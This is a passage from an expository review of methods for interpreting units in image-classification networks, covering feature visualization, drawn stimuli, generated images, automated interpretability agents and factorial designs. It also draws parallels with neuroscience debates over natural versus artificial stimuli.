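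Someone who controls a network can also alter it so that its visualizations or exemplars mislead, with little or no effect on how it labels photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form ideas about a unit but not to confirm those ideas, and always combining the visualizations with other evidence.

### Photographs that return through the regulariser

A newer method makes optimised images more realistic by copying statistics from photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until it activates the channels in several layers about as much as 50 reference images do, instead of maximising a unit's activation. For a hidden unit, the references are the small patches of ImageNet training photographs that activate the unit most.

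For each channel, the program sorts the activations from all positions in the image, from lowest to highest. If *z*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th value for the new image and *z̄*₍ᵢ₎ is the average *i*th value for the references, the program minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(z_{(i)} - \bar z_{(i)}\big)^2$$

over the *D* positions. Sorting discards the locations, so the image has to contain the right amount of each pattern but can put it anywhere. If the references show one eye and the new image shows twenty, the channels that respond to eyes will be active in too many places, and the program will remove some of them. This avoids the endless repetition that is typical of older visualizations.

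Matching the references also brings back the correlations that optimisation was supposed to avoid. Görgün and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a bird's beak. The unit doesn't respond to grass, but grass appears in many pictures of birds, so the channels that respond to grass are active in the references. An image that matches the references will then contain grass, and a viewer may conclude that the unit responds to it.

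To fix this, they multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response, which they calculate by tracing the response backwards through the network. In one example, a unit responds to ears, and a channel in an earlier layer is strongly active on the background. The tracing gives that channel almost no weight, so the background disappears from the visualization. The same step could in principle remove beaks from the image for a feather unit, if the tracing correctly separates what the unit uses from what happens to be nearby.

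Görgün and colleagues showed how much the reference photographs matter by adding photographs from other classes to the 50 references when they made images for ImageNet classes. They then checked whether two networks recognised the intended class: the ResNet-50 for which they had made the images, and CLIP, which they had not used to make them.

| Photographs added from other classes | Recognised by the ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
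|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The added photographs made the images harder for CLIP to recognise, but this problem didn't show in the ResNet-50's outputs. A researcher who only checks that an image has the intended effect on the network can therefore miss features that came from the references. This experiment used class outputs, for which the method normally omits the tracing step, so it doesn't show how well tracing would guard against this problem for hidden units.

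Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to rate how well images made for hidden units matched the patches that activate those units most. Volunteers rated images from their method as much closer matches than images from Fel and colleagues' method. But the new method builds its images to match such patches, so a close resemblance is expected and does not show which feature causes the response. Görgün and colleagues also gave 42 people a version of the test with covered photographs. For nine hidden units, people were right 95% of the time with the new images, against 89% and 87% with two older methods. No group did the test without reference images, and people in earlier studies could often guess the answer from the covered photographs alone.

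The older methods sometimes fail at their own task of activating a unit strongly. Görgün and colleagues compared images made for 90 hidden units in a ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that most activated each unit. An image made by the method from *Feature Visualization* activated the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph from its 50 only 31% of the time, compared with 56% for the new method.

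### Drawing curves

Researchers with a hypothesis about what a unit responds to can draw images to test it. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten units in an early layer of GoogLeNet that seem to respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Many of the photographs that most activate one of these units, number 379, show clocks, so the photographs alone leave it unclear whether the unit responds to clocks or to curves. A drawn curve has no numbers or hands. If it activates the unit strongly, the unit can respond without the rest of the clock.

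The researchers drew curves with many combinations of orientation and curvature and recorded each unit's response. Some simple drawings raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average for ImageNet images. The drawings that activated a unit most were similar in orientation and curvature to its feature visualization. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference.

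A tuning curve plots such results, with the varied property on the horizontal axis and the unit's activation on the vertical axis. If the property is orientation, the peak is at the orientation that activates the unit most, and the peak's width shows how far a curve in the image can turn before the unit stops responding. A flat line would mean that orientation doesn't affect the unit's activation. A second peak would mean that the unit also responds to another orientation, as some units in earlier layers do to curves that face the opposite way. Together, the ten units' peaks covered nearly all orientations, with a few gaps that other units help to fill.

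When two properties vary at once, the graph becomes a heatmap. For the curve units, the heatmaps showed rough triangles, because the units responded to a wider range of orientations when the curves were tighter. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this to geometry, since a tight curve contains many orientations and a full circle contains all of them. The heatmaps also had thin streaks, where a barely visible change to the drawing altered the activation by several standard deviations. A tuning curve with only a few points could easily miss such changes.

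Because a unit that responds strongly to curves may also respond to other shapes, Cammarata and colleagues also drew angles, which share parts of their outline with curves. The units responded when one side of an angle lined up with their preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to the curve's shape. The response increased as the researchers gradually rounded the corners. This is good evidence that the smooth bend matters, not just a line at the right slant.

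Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops by hand to measure how often curves account for unit 379's behaviour on photographs, which drawings cannot show. He did this without seeing how strongly each crop activated the unit. Almost all the crops that activated it strongly showed suitable curves. But such crops are rare, because the unit is active on only 11% of inputs, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. They suspect that many of the remaining crops contain faint curves that Cammarata missed.

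The same approach has worked for other units in early layers. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses tuning curves for units that respond where fine detail meets a smooth area. This often happens at the edge of an object, so exemplars could suggest that the units detect object boundaries, but they also respond to changes in detail where there is no boundary. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers set the weights of artificial curve units by hand and found that they responded to drawn curves much as the trained units do. Rebuilding a unit from a description tests that description more strictly than checking it against the unit's top images.

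### Units that are hard to draw

An experimenter who draws the images chooses which properties vary, and can't discover a preference for something that none of the drawings include. For example, feature visualizations of the curve units contain short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Drawings of plain curves alone would not have revealed these lines. Cammarata and colleagues did not expect them and have no settled explanation, though they mention the marks around a clock face as one possible source.

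This problem gets worse in later layers. A few numbers can describe a curve, but no short list of numbers can describe a feather, a dog's muzzle or a cup. Each additional property also multiplies the number of images needed. With 50 values for each property, two properties require 2,500 images and six require more than 15 billion.

Cammarata and colleagues found an intermediate case in unit 406, one layer after the ten curve units. In tests with drawn curves, it seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, so the researchers think it detects tilted circles. The tests with drawings measured the unit's responses accurately, but the researchers needed photographs to interpret them.

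Studies of this kind also take a lot of time. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve units but spent months. Much of that time went into confirming the units' main function, which they had found at first glance, and working out details.

### Pictures generated from a description

Text-to-image models can produce pictures of feathers without a mathematical definition of a feather. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses these models to test descriptions of units. The model generates 50 pictures from a description, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary control photographs, such as those in ImageNet's validation set. One score is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more strongly than a control photograph does. The other is the difference between the average activations on the two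 sets, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the control photographs.

They first tried the method on outputs whose correct description is known. In four networks, the first score was 0.98 or 0.99 for the right class name and 0.44 to 0.49 for a random one. They then compared ways of describing hidden units. Descriptions from CLIP-Dissect and from INVERT, which matches a unit to labelled concepts, usually scored well. Those from MILAN, an earlier captioning method, averaged below 0.65 in most cases. MILAN's descriptions included phrases like "white areas", which are hard to turn into a picture, so a low score may partly reflect the generator's limits.

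The test can reject a description that is completely wrong, but it does much less to separate features that occur together. Suppose the feather unit responds more strongly to every picture with feathers than to any picture without them. About 6.1% of the control photographs come from ImageNet's bird, feather boa and quill classes. If the generated pictures activate the unit as strongly as these photographs do, they will win every comparison with the other 93.9% and half of the comparisons with the feathered ones. The score is

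$$0.939 + \frac{0.061}{2} \approx 0.97$$

The description "feathers" therefore scores about 0.97, and "birds" scores about the same because the generator will draw birds with feathers. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask for pictures that fit only one of the descriptions.

### Agents that design their own experiments

An AI agent can choose such pictures after seeing how the unit responds to earlier ones. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent built around OpenAI's early vision-language model GPT-4V. MAIA writes short programs that run experiments on a unit. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet validation photographs that activate the unit most, generate pictures from text, edit existing pictures and measure the unit's response to any of them. In one experiment, it added antelope horns to a picture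 of a horse to test whether the horns changed the activation. In another, it compared a bow tie on a pet with a bow tie on a child.

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA's descriptions of 100 units in each of three networks with descriptions from MILAN and, for a quarter of the units, from human experts. A language model used each description to write prompts for images that should or should not activate the unit. A second language model chose the seven prompts that fit the description best and the seven that fit it least, and the researchers generated images from them and measured the unit's activations. MAIA's descriptions predicted strong activations better than MILAN's and were often as good as the experts'.

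The pictures not meant to activate the unit showed unrelated things, such as a red bus or a field of flowers. The description "birds" could therefore do well for the feather unit on this test too. Pooling the prompts from all three sources helps only if one of the prompts produces a picture of feathers without a bird. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test depends on the descriptions to produce informative pictures. They also found that MAIA needed human guidance, because it tended to look for evidence that supported its first hypothesis and to draw conclusions from very few pictures.

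*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces SAIA, a version of MAIA that can build on the results of its earlier experiments and run on newer models. Its editing tool is meant to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the attribute under test. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a similar agent to name learned directions as well as single units. This agent starts with a set of exemplars and must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. Its instructions recommend one to three pictures or edits per step, which keeps the cost down but makes it easy for a single odd picture to mislead the agent.

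Agents can also fail to reach any conclusion. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with a newer OpenAI model, and the first run gave no description for about 10 units in a ResNet-50 and 20 in a vision transformer. The paper also tried other vision-language models, which often lost track of the images or wrote programs that would not run. Such failures should be less common with newer models, but a model that writes better programs still has to choose the right comparison.

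### With and without feathers, with and without a bird

The right comparison for the feather unit varies whether the picture contains feathers separately from whether it contains a bird. The four kinds of picture could be a goldfinch on a twig, a small bundle of feathers on the same twig, the goldfinch with bare skin, and the twig alone. The possible explanations for the unit's responses then predict different results.

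| What activates the unit | Goldfinch | Feathers alone | Bird without feathers | Twig alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | High | High | Low | Low |
| Another part of the bird, such as the beak | High | Low | High | Low |
| Either feathers or another part of the bird | High | High | High | Low |
| Feathers and another part of the bird together | High | Low | Low | Low |
| The twig or the background | High | High | High | High |

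The trial with the parrot and the teapot compares only a picture with both and a picture with neither. The first four explanations in the table make the same prediction for that comparison. The pictures in the two middle columns distinguish between these explanations, but such pictures are rare among photographs.

Real activations will rarely be simply high or low, so it helps to calculate the effects. Let *a* with a subscript be the average activation for each kind of picture, with *f* for feathers, *b* for a bird and 0 for neither:

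$$\text{feather effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{fb} - a_b) + (a_f - a_0)\big]$$

$$\text{bird effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{fb} - a_f) + (a_b - a_0)\big]$$

$$\text{interaction} = a_{fb} - a_f - a_b + a_0$$

Suppose the averages are 3.2 for the goldfinch, 2.9 for feathers alone, 0.5 for the bird without feathers and 0.1 for the twig. The feather effect is 2.75, the bird effect is 0.35 and the interaction is −0.1. The unit responds mainly to feathers and slightly to something else about the bird.

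The interaction matters when the two effects are equal. If only the goldfinch activates the unit, at 3.2, and the other three pictures give 0.1, both effects are 1.55 and the interaction is 3.1. If the twig gives 0.1 and the other three pictures give 3.2, both effects are again 1.55, but the interaction is −3.1. A positive interaction thus indicates that the unit needs both features, and a negative one indicates that either is enough.

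The feathers should cover the same share of the picture whether they are on the goldfinch or in the feather boa. If the boa filled twice as much of the frame as the goldfinch's plumage, it could give twice the activation, and the bird would seem to suppress the unit. The experiment also needs many scenes, so that the result doesn't depend on one goldfinch or one twig.

A unit that responds strongly to feathers alone might be responding to anything soft and fluffy, which researchers could test with pictures of wool or fur. A large bird effect would not show whether the beak, the eyes or the outline is responsible. To find out, the researcher would need another set of four pictures, perhaps one for each combination of beak or no beak and feathers or no feathers.

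### Errors from generators and editors

Generators learn from photographs in which birds have feathers, so a request for a bird without feathers may produce one with short feathers, or one that looks wrong in other ways. A generator is therefore most likely to get wrong the pictures that would be most informative. Kopf and colleagues also warn that a generator may have learned little about concepts that were missing from its training data. Someone has to check that the pictures show what was intended, preferably without knowing how the unit responded.

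Editing an existing photograph keeps more of the scene the same, but removing a bird's feathers may also change its outline, the colour of its beak or the sharpness of the leaves behind it. The researcher can limit this by copying only the edited region back into the original photograph. Another control is an edit that should not matter, such as changing the colour of a twig. If this alters the activation as much as removing the feathers does, the change in activation is weak evidence that the unit responds to feathers.

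A network may also respond differently to a picture because the picture is artificial. Kopf and colleagues compared generated pictures and photographs for 50 classes in each of four networks. The generated pictures activated the output for the correct class slightly more on average, but the difference was small compared with the variation between classes. This result is much more reassuring than those for optimised images in *Don't trust your eyes*, although the two studies used different measures. However, the comparison covered only typical examples of familiar classes and the networks' final outputs, so it doesn't show how a hidden unit would respond to an unusual picture, such as one of a bald goldfinch.

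Real photographs can help show whether a result comes from how the images were generated or edited. Generated goldfinches should activate the unit about as strongly as photographs of goldfinches do, and generated boas about as strongly as ImageNet's boas. To test birds without feathers, a researcher could photograph plucked chickens at a butcher's. If the chicken photographs and the edited goldfinches both leave the unit almost inactive, the editing probably didn't cause the result.

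## The same dispute in research on visual neurons

Neuroscientists who study vision face the same choice between photographs and purpose-made images. In a typical experiment, they record a neuron's electrical pulses, called spikes, while an animal looks at a screen. Traditionally the screen showed artificial images such as bars, spots and gratings (regular patterns of light and dark stripes). As photographs and films became popular alternatives, the journal Nature Neuroscience published two articles in December 2005 that took opposite views of them. Much of the argument concerns V1, the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes.

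### The 2005 exchange

Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, accept that a good model of a neuron should predict its response to any image, including a natural scene. But they argue that researchers should build such models with artificial images and then test them with natural ones.

Rust and Movshon's main premise is that natural images contain many correlated features, and that nobody understands the correlations well. The images that make a neuron fire may therefore share a feature that has no effect on it, like the foliage in the earlier example. Rust and Movshon say researchers can easily correct for the correlations if the neuron works in a simple way. But if researchers don't know how the neuron works, the correction depends on assumptions about what they are trying to find out.

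Early models of V1 neurons compared the image with one or two filters, much as the first layer of a convolutional network does. Researchers later found that these neurons also adjust to brightness and contrast, that their responses depend on what the animal has just seen, and that patterns in the surrounding area can suppress them. According to Rust and Movshon, all these discoveries came from artificial images. So when a model predicts responses to natural images badly, they suspect that it leaves out known mechanisms, and see no need to assume unknown ones. If a model with all the known mechanisms still failed on photographs, researchers would need specially designed images to find out what was missing.

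They make an exception for exploration. In higher visual areas, where researchers know much less about how neurons work, natural images may be the best or only way to begin.

Felsen and Dan (2005) conclude in *A natural approach to studying vision* that natural stimuli are vital for progress in vision research. To explain how the brain processes what animals encounter in nature, researchers need to know both what natural stimuli are like and how neurons respond to them. Most existing ideas about sensory processing came from simple artificial stimuli, which may not be enough to explain how vision works in real life.

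The conclusion is stronger if responses to simple images are a poor guide to responses to natural ones. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* (Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant, 2015) gives a reason to expect this. If the visual system were linear, its response to a picture would be the sum of its responses to the picture's parts, so simple patterns could reveal everything about how it responds. Because it is nonlinear, its behaviour over a narrow range of images may not extend to others.

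### Evidence from recordings and brain scans

Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, found an example of this in V1 neurons of anaesthetised cats. They first estimated the one or two patterns that each neuron responds to. For every image, they then calculated *x*, the strength of the pattern in the image, and fitted the neuron's response *r* with

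$$r = r_0 + \beta x^2$$

where β measures how sensitive the neuron is to the pattern. They did this for natural images and for random ones, which they had matched to the natural images frame by frame in both overall contrast and *x*. If nothing but the pattern affected the neuron, β would be the same for both.

For complex cells, which respond to a pattern in any of several nearby positions, β was significantly higher for natural images (24 patterns in 14 cells). For 14 simple cells, whose responses depend more on the pattern's position, β did not differ significantly. Felsen and colleagues traced the effect to how light and dark components line up in natural images, rather than to the amount of coarse and fine detail.

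This supports Felsen and Dan, because random images alone would have led researchers to underestimate how sensitive complex cells are in natural scenes. But the researchers also needed artificial images. They needed the matched random images as a comparison for β, and they found the cause by making images that shared only some properties with natural ones.

Neurons can also look more predictable in the laboratory than they are in natural conditions. *Context Matters*, a study of V1 in macaque monkeys, reports that gratings accounted for a median of 10% of the variation in neurons' spiking, and natural films for only 3%. But natural films can hide a property that artificial images reveal. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (2026) looked for the scale at which cells in the retina combine detail from neighbouring points. Random noise revealed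 a best scale, but a natural film did not, probably because natural scenes contain mostly coarse patterns, so blurring the finest detail hardly changes them.

Lescroart and colleagues encountered the problem of correlated features in a study of human responses to natural images. They scanned four people who looked at 1,386 photographs, and tried to explain the activity of three brain areas that respond to scenes. One model used the amount of coarse and fine detail at different orientations, another used the distance to the main objects, and a third used the categories of objects in the picture. They fitted each model to 1,260 photographs and tested it on the other 126.

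They then calculated how much each model explained that the others could not. With two features, the calculation is

$$\text{unique}_{A} = R^2_{AB} - R^2_{B}$$

where *R*² is the share of the variation in activity that a model explains. Suppose that feathers alone explain 30% of a unit's variation, beaks alone explain 29%, and the two together explain 31%. Then feathers uniquely explain 2% and beaks 1%, and the remaining 28% could belong to either. Lescroart and colleagues found much the same pattern. The three models explained largely the same variation and little of their own, so the researchers concluded that there was no good reason to prefer any of them.

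The photographs in this study were not the ones that activated the areas most, so choosing images from the whole range of responses does not by itself separate correlated features. Lescroart and colleagues still favour natural images, because pictures chosen to vary one feature may not show how the brain responds to other kinds of pictures.

Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, show that a faulty model can perform well on a large collection of photographs. They studied a model of early vision that researchers had fitted to a database of distorted photographs, using people's ratings of how visible the distortions were. The model predicted the ratings well but failed to reproduce basic features of masking, in which a pattern becomes harder to see against a similar background. They found the fault by testing the model on simple striped patterns against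 striped backgrounds, which also helped them correct it. The corrected model was still competitive on the photographs, so they could not have used the database to determine which version was right.

The disagreement has narrowed since 2005. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, argues that both sides want to know how neurons behave over a wide range of inputs, using images that engage their normal mechanisms. Many neurons beyond the early stages of vision respond to so few images that random noise would almost never include one, so natural images are a faster way to find what activates them. Victor also considers computer-generated images useful, since they can activate such neurons more strongly than photographs do.

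### Describing monkey neurons in words

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) combines ImageNet photographs with generated images. The researchers studied 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4, a later area where neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. Because a monkey could not view all of ImageNet, they used "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's response from recordings made while monkeys looked at natural images. They kept only the neurons whose twins predicted responses to new images reasonably well, 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4.

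Lad and colleagues ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through the twins and took the 15 that activated each neuron most and the 15 that activated it least. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each image. It then compared the captions, without the images, and hypothesized what activates or suppresses the neuron. They used captions because vision-language models are poor at comparing many images at once.

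The researchers tested each hypothesis by having Gemini write 15 prompts for activating images and 15 for suppressing ones, which an image generator turned into pictures. They rotated each picture, shifted it slightly and changed its size by up to 10%, and kept the version with the most extreme predicted response. A hypothesis for activation succeeded if this response was above the 95th percentile for ImageNet images, and one for suppression succeeded if it was below the 5th. As a control, they searched the same rotations and shifts of random ImageNet images. They tested suppression only in neurons with enough background activity to suppress.

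| Hypothesis | Neurons | Generated images reach the extreme 5% | Random images do | Generated images reach the extreme 1% | Random images do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activation | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, activation | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, suppression | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, suppression | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

Generated images thus passed the 95th percentile for 96% of neurons in both areas, compared with roughly 10% for random images. The comparison may flatter the hypotheses, though. According to the paper, the figures for generated images use each neuron's best picture. If someone draws 15 random ImageNet images, the chance that at least one is above the 95th percentile is

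$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

even without rotating anything. The control figures are so much lower that they probably don't use the best of 15. At the 99th percentile, the same calculation gives 14%, which is still far below the 80% or more for generated images. The hypotheses therefore contain real information about what activates the neurons, even if the exact size of the advantage is unclear.

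Suppression in V1 was harder to describe. Lad and colleagues suggest that too many different images may suppress a V1 neuron for one description to cover, or that words and image generators are too imprecise for features such as the exact angle of an edge. The search over rotations hides some of this imprecision. Orientation is one of the main things V1 neurons respond to, but a description with the wrong angle could still pass because the researchers tried all angles and kept the best.

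The test also cannot show that every feature in a description matters. One V4 neuron seems to respond to round, glossy, eye-like shapes with bright highlights, surrounded by skin. Pictures with all these features activate its twin strongly, but a dark disc with a white dot might activate it just as strongly. To find out which features matter, the researchers would have to remove them one at a time.

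The 95th percentile is also fairly lenient for this purpose, since it falls around rank 60,000 of 1.2 million images, while the descriptions come from the top 15. As in the tests of networks with generated pictures, the description "birds" could pass the test even if the neuron responds to feathers.

All these results are predictions, because no monkey saw the generated images. Each V4 twin is a weighted mixture of features from a ResNet-50, so in this respect the study resembles work on learned directions in networks. Lad and colleagues point out that this ResNet-50, Gemini and the image generator all learned from data that overlap heavily with ImageNet, which also supplied the photographs. The models' outputs might therefore be consistent with one another for familiar kinds of picture without being correct about the neuron. Random images do much worse when tested on the same twins, so shared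 training cannot explain the whole result, but the result may not extend to pictures unlike ImageNet's.

Similar digital twins have done well in tests on living animals, which is somewhat reassuring. But Victor notes that generated images have also revealed substantial differences between real V4 neurons and models of them. Generated images are therefore good for testing descriptions, but predictions for unusual images most need checking on real neurons.

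### Related concepts and edited images

*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) adds the comparisons that Lad and colleagues' test lacks. Its method, BrainTRACE, uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that each contain a great many neurons. BrainTRACE starts with a concept, such as "surfing", and looks for voxels that respond to it. Researchers usually choose the voxels that respond most strongly to pictures of the concept, but pictures of surfing also contain water, people and certain poses.

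For each of 260 concepts, BrainTRACE generates pictures that show the concept and pictures of ten things that might accompany it, such as a beach or a wave. It also removes the concept from some of the pictures that show it, changing as little else as possible. A vision-language model checks the results, and another network predicts how each voxel would respond.

A voxel's specificity score has two parts. Let *ā*₊ be its average response to pictures of the concept, and *ā*₁₀ its average response to the ten related pictures that activate it most. For each edited picture *x*, let *x*ₑ be one of its edited versions. The score is

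$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[(\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{10}) + \operatorname{mean}_x\big(a(x) - \max_e a(x_e)\big)\Big]$$

A positive score means that the voxel responds more to the concept than to the most distracting alternatives.

For one participant, Golbari and colleagues first chose regions by activation, using an earlier method called MindSimulator. The regions for 73.4% of the concepts had negative specificity scores, which the researchers count as false positives. They then chose regions by specificity instead, and reported none for concepts that scored below zero on the first set of pictures. False positives fell to 23% of concepts, and the share of concepts with regions that passed rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. More than a third of the regions BrainTRACE reported still failed on new pictures.

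The score is strict, so some of the 73.4% of regions that fail may still respond to their concept. Suppose a voxel's responses to 100 related pictures follow a normal distribution. The ten highest average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the first part of the voxel's score is positive only if its response to the concept exceeds the mean by more than that. A region that responds to surfing but also quite strongly to waves could easily fail.

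BrainTRACE also has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses regions by the same kind of score the researchers use to judge them. Scans of people looking at real photographs are a more independent check. For the 50 best concepts of each method, the average margin over related photographs was 0.71 standard deviations for BrainTRACE's regions and 0.27 for MindSimulator's. But when the researchers tested whether each region's margin was higher for its own concept than for others, the difference was significant in only 47 of 260 cases in the scans, compared with 173 in the predictions. They attribute much of this shortfall to a lack of suitable photographs in the scan data. Nobody has yet scanned people looking at the edited pictures.

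The generated pictures also have faults. For "sky" and "reflection", some pictures meant to lack the concept still showed it, which would make a region that responds to the concept look unspecific. Golbari and colleagues also acknowledge that a region may be specific only compared with the alternatives they tried.

### What applies to artificial units

Rust and Movshon's objection to natural images applies to artificial units without much change, because the correlations are in the photographs. Their exception for exploration also applies, since looking at exemplars is a sensible way to form a hypothesis about a unit in a late layer.

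The experiment on complex cells suggests that these images should often be edited photographs rather than simple drawings. Network units are also nonlinear, so a feather on a blank background may activate a unit more or less strongly than the same feather in a natural scene. Researchers could also easily copy BrainTRACE's use of difficult alternatives, for example by testing a feather unit with pictures of palm fronds as well as wool and fur.

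Felsen and Dan's argument is in one way stronger for networks. Framed photographs from the web are exactly the kind of input that shaped the units of a network trained on ImageNet, but they are only a rough substitute for what an animal sees as it moves around.

Other considerations matter less for networks. Lad and colleagues note that traditional experiments show a neuron hundreds or thousands of images, so physiologists must avoid using many that produce no response. Neurons are also noisy and change with recent experience. Lescroart and colleagues showed each test photograph 12 times to get reliable measurements. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so researchers can measure even a small effect of an edit with one run. Researchers can also test the unit itself, so they don't need a digital twin.

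Because researchers can show a network unlimited images, they can test thousands of image edits on a single unit, which would not be feasible for most neurons. They still need to choose the images well, since ten million more web photographs of birds would also show feathers and beaks together.
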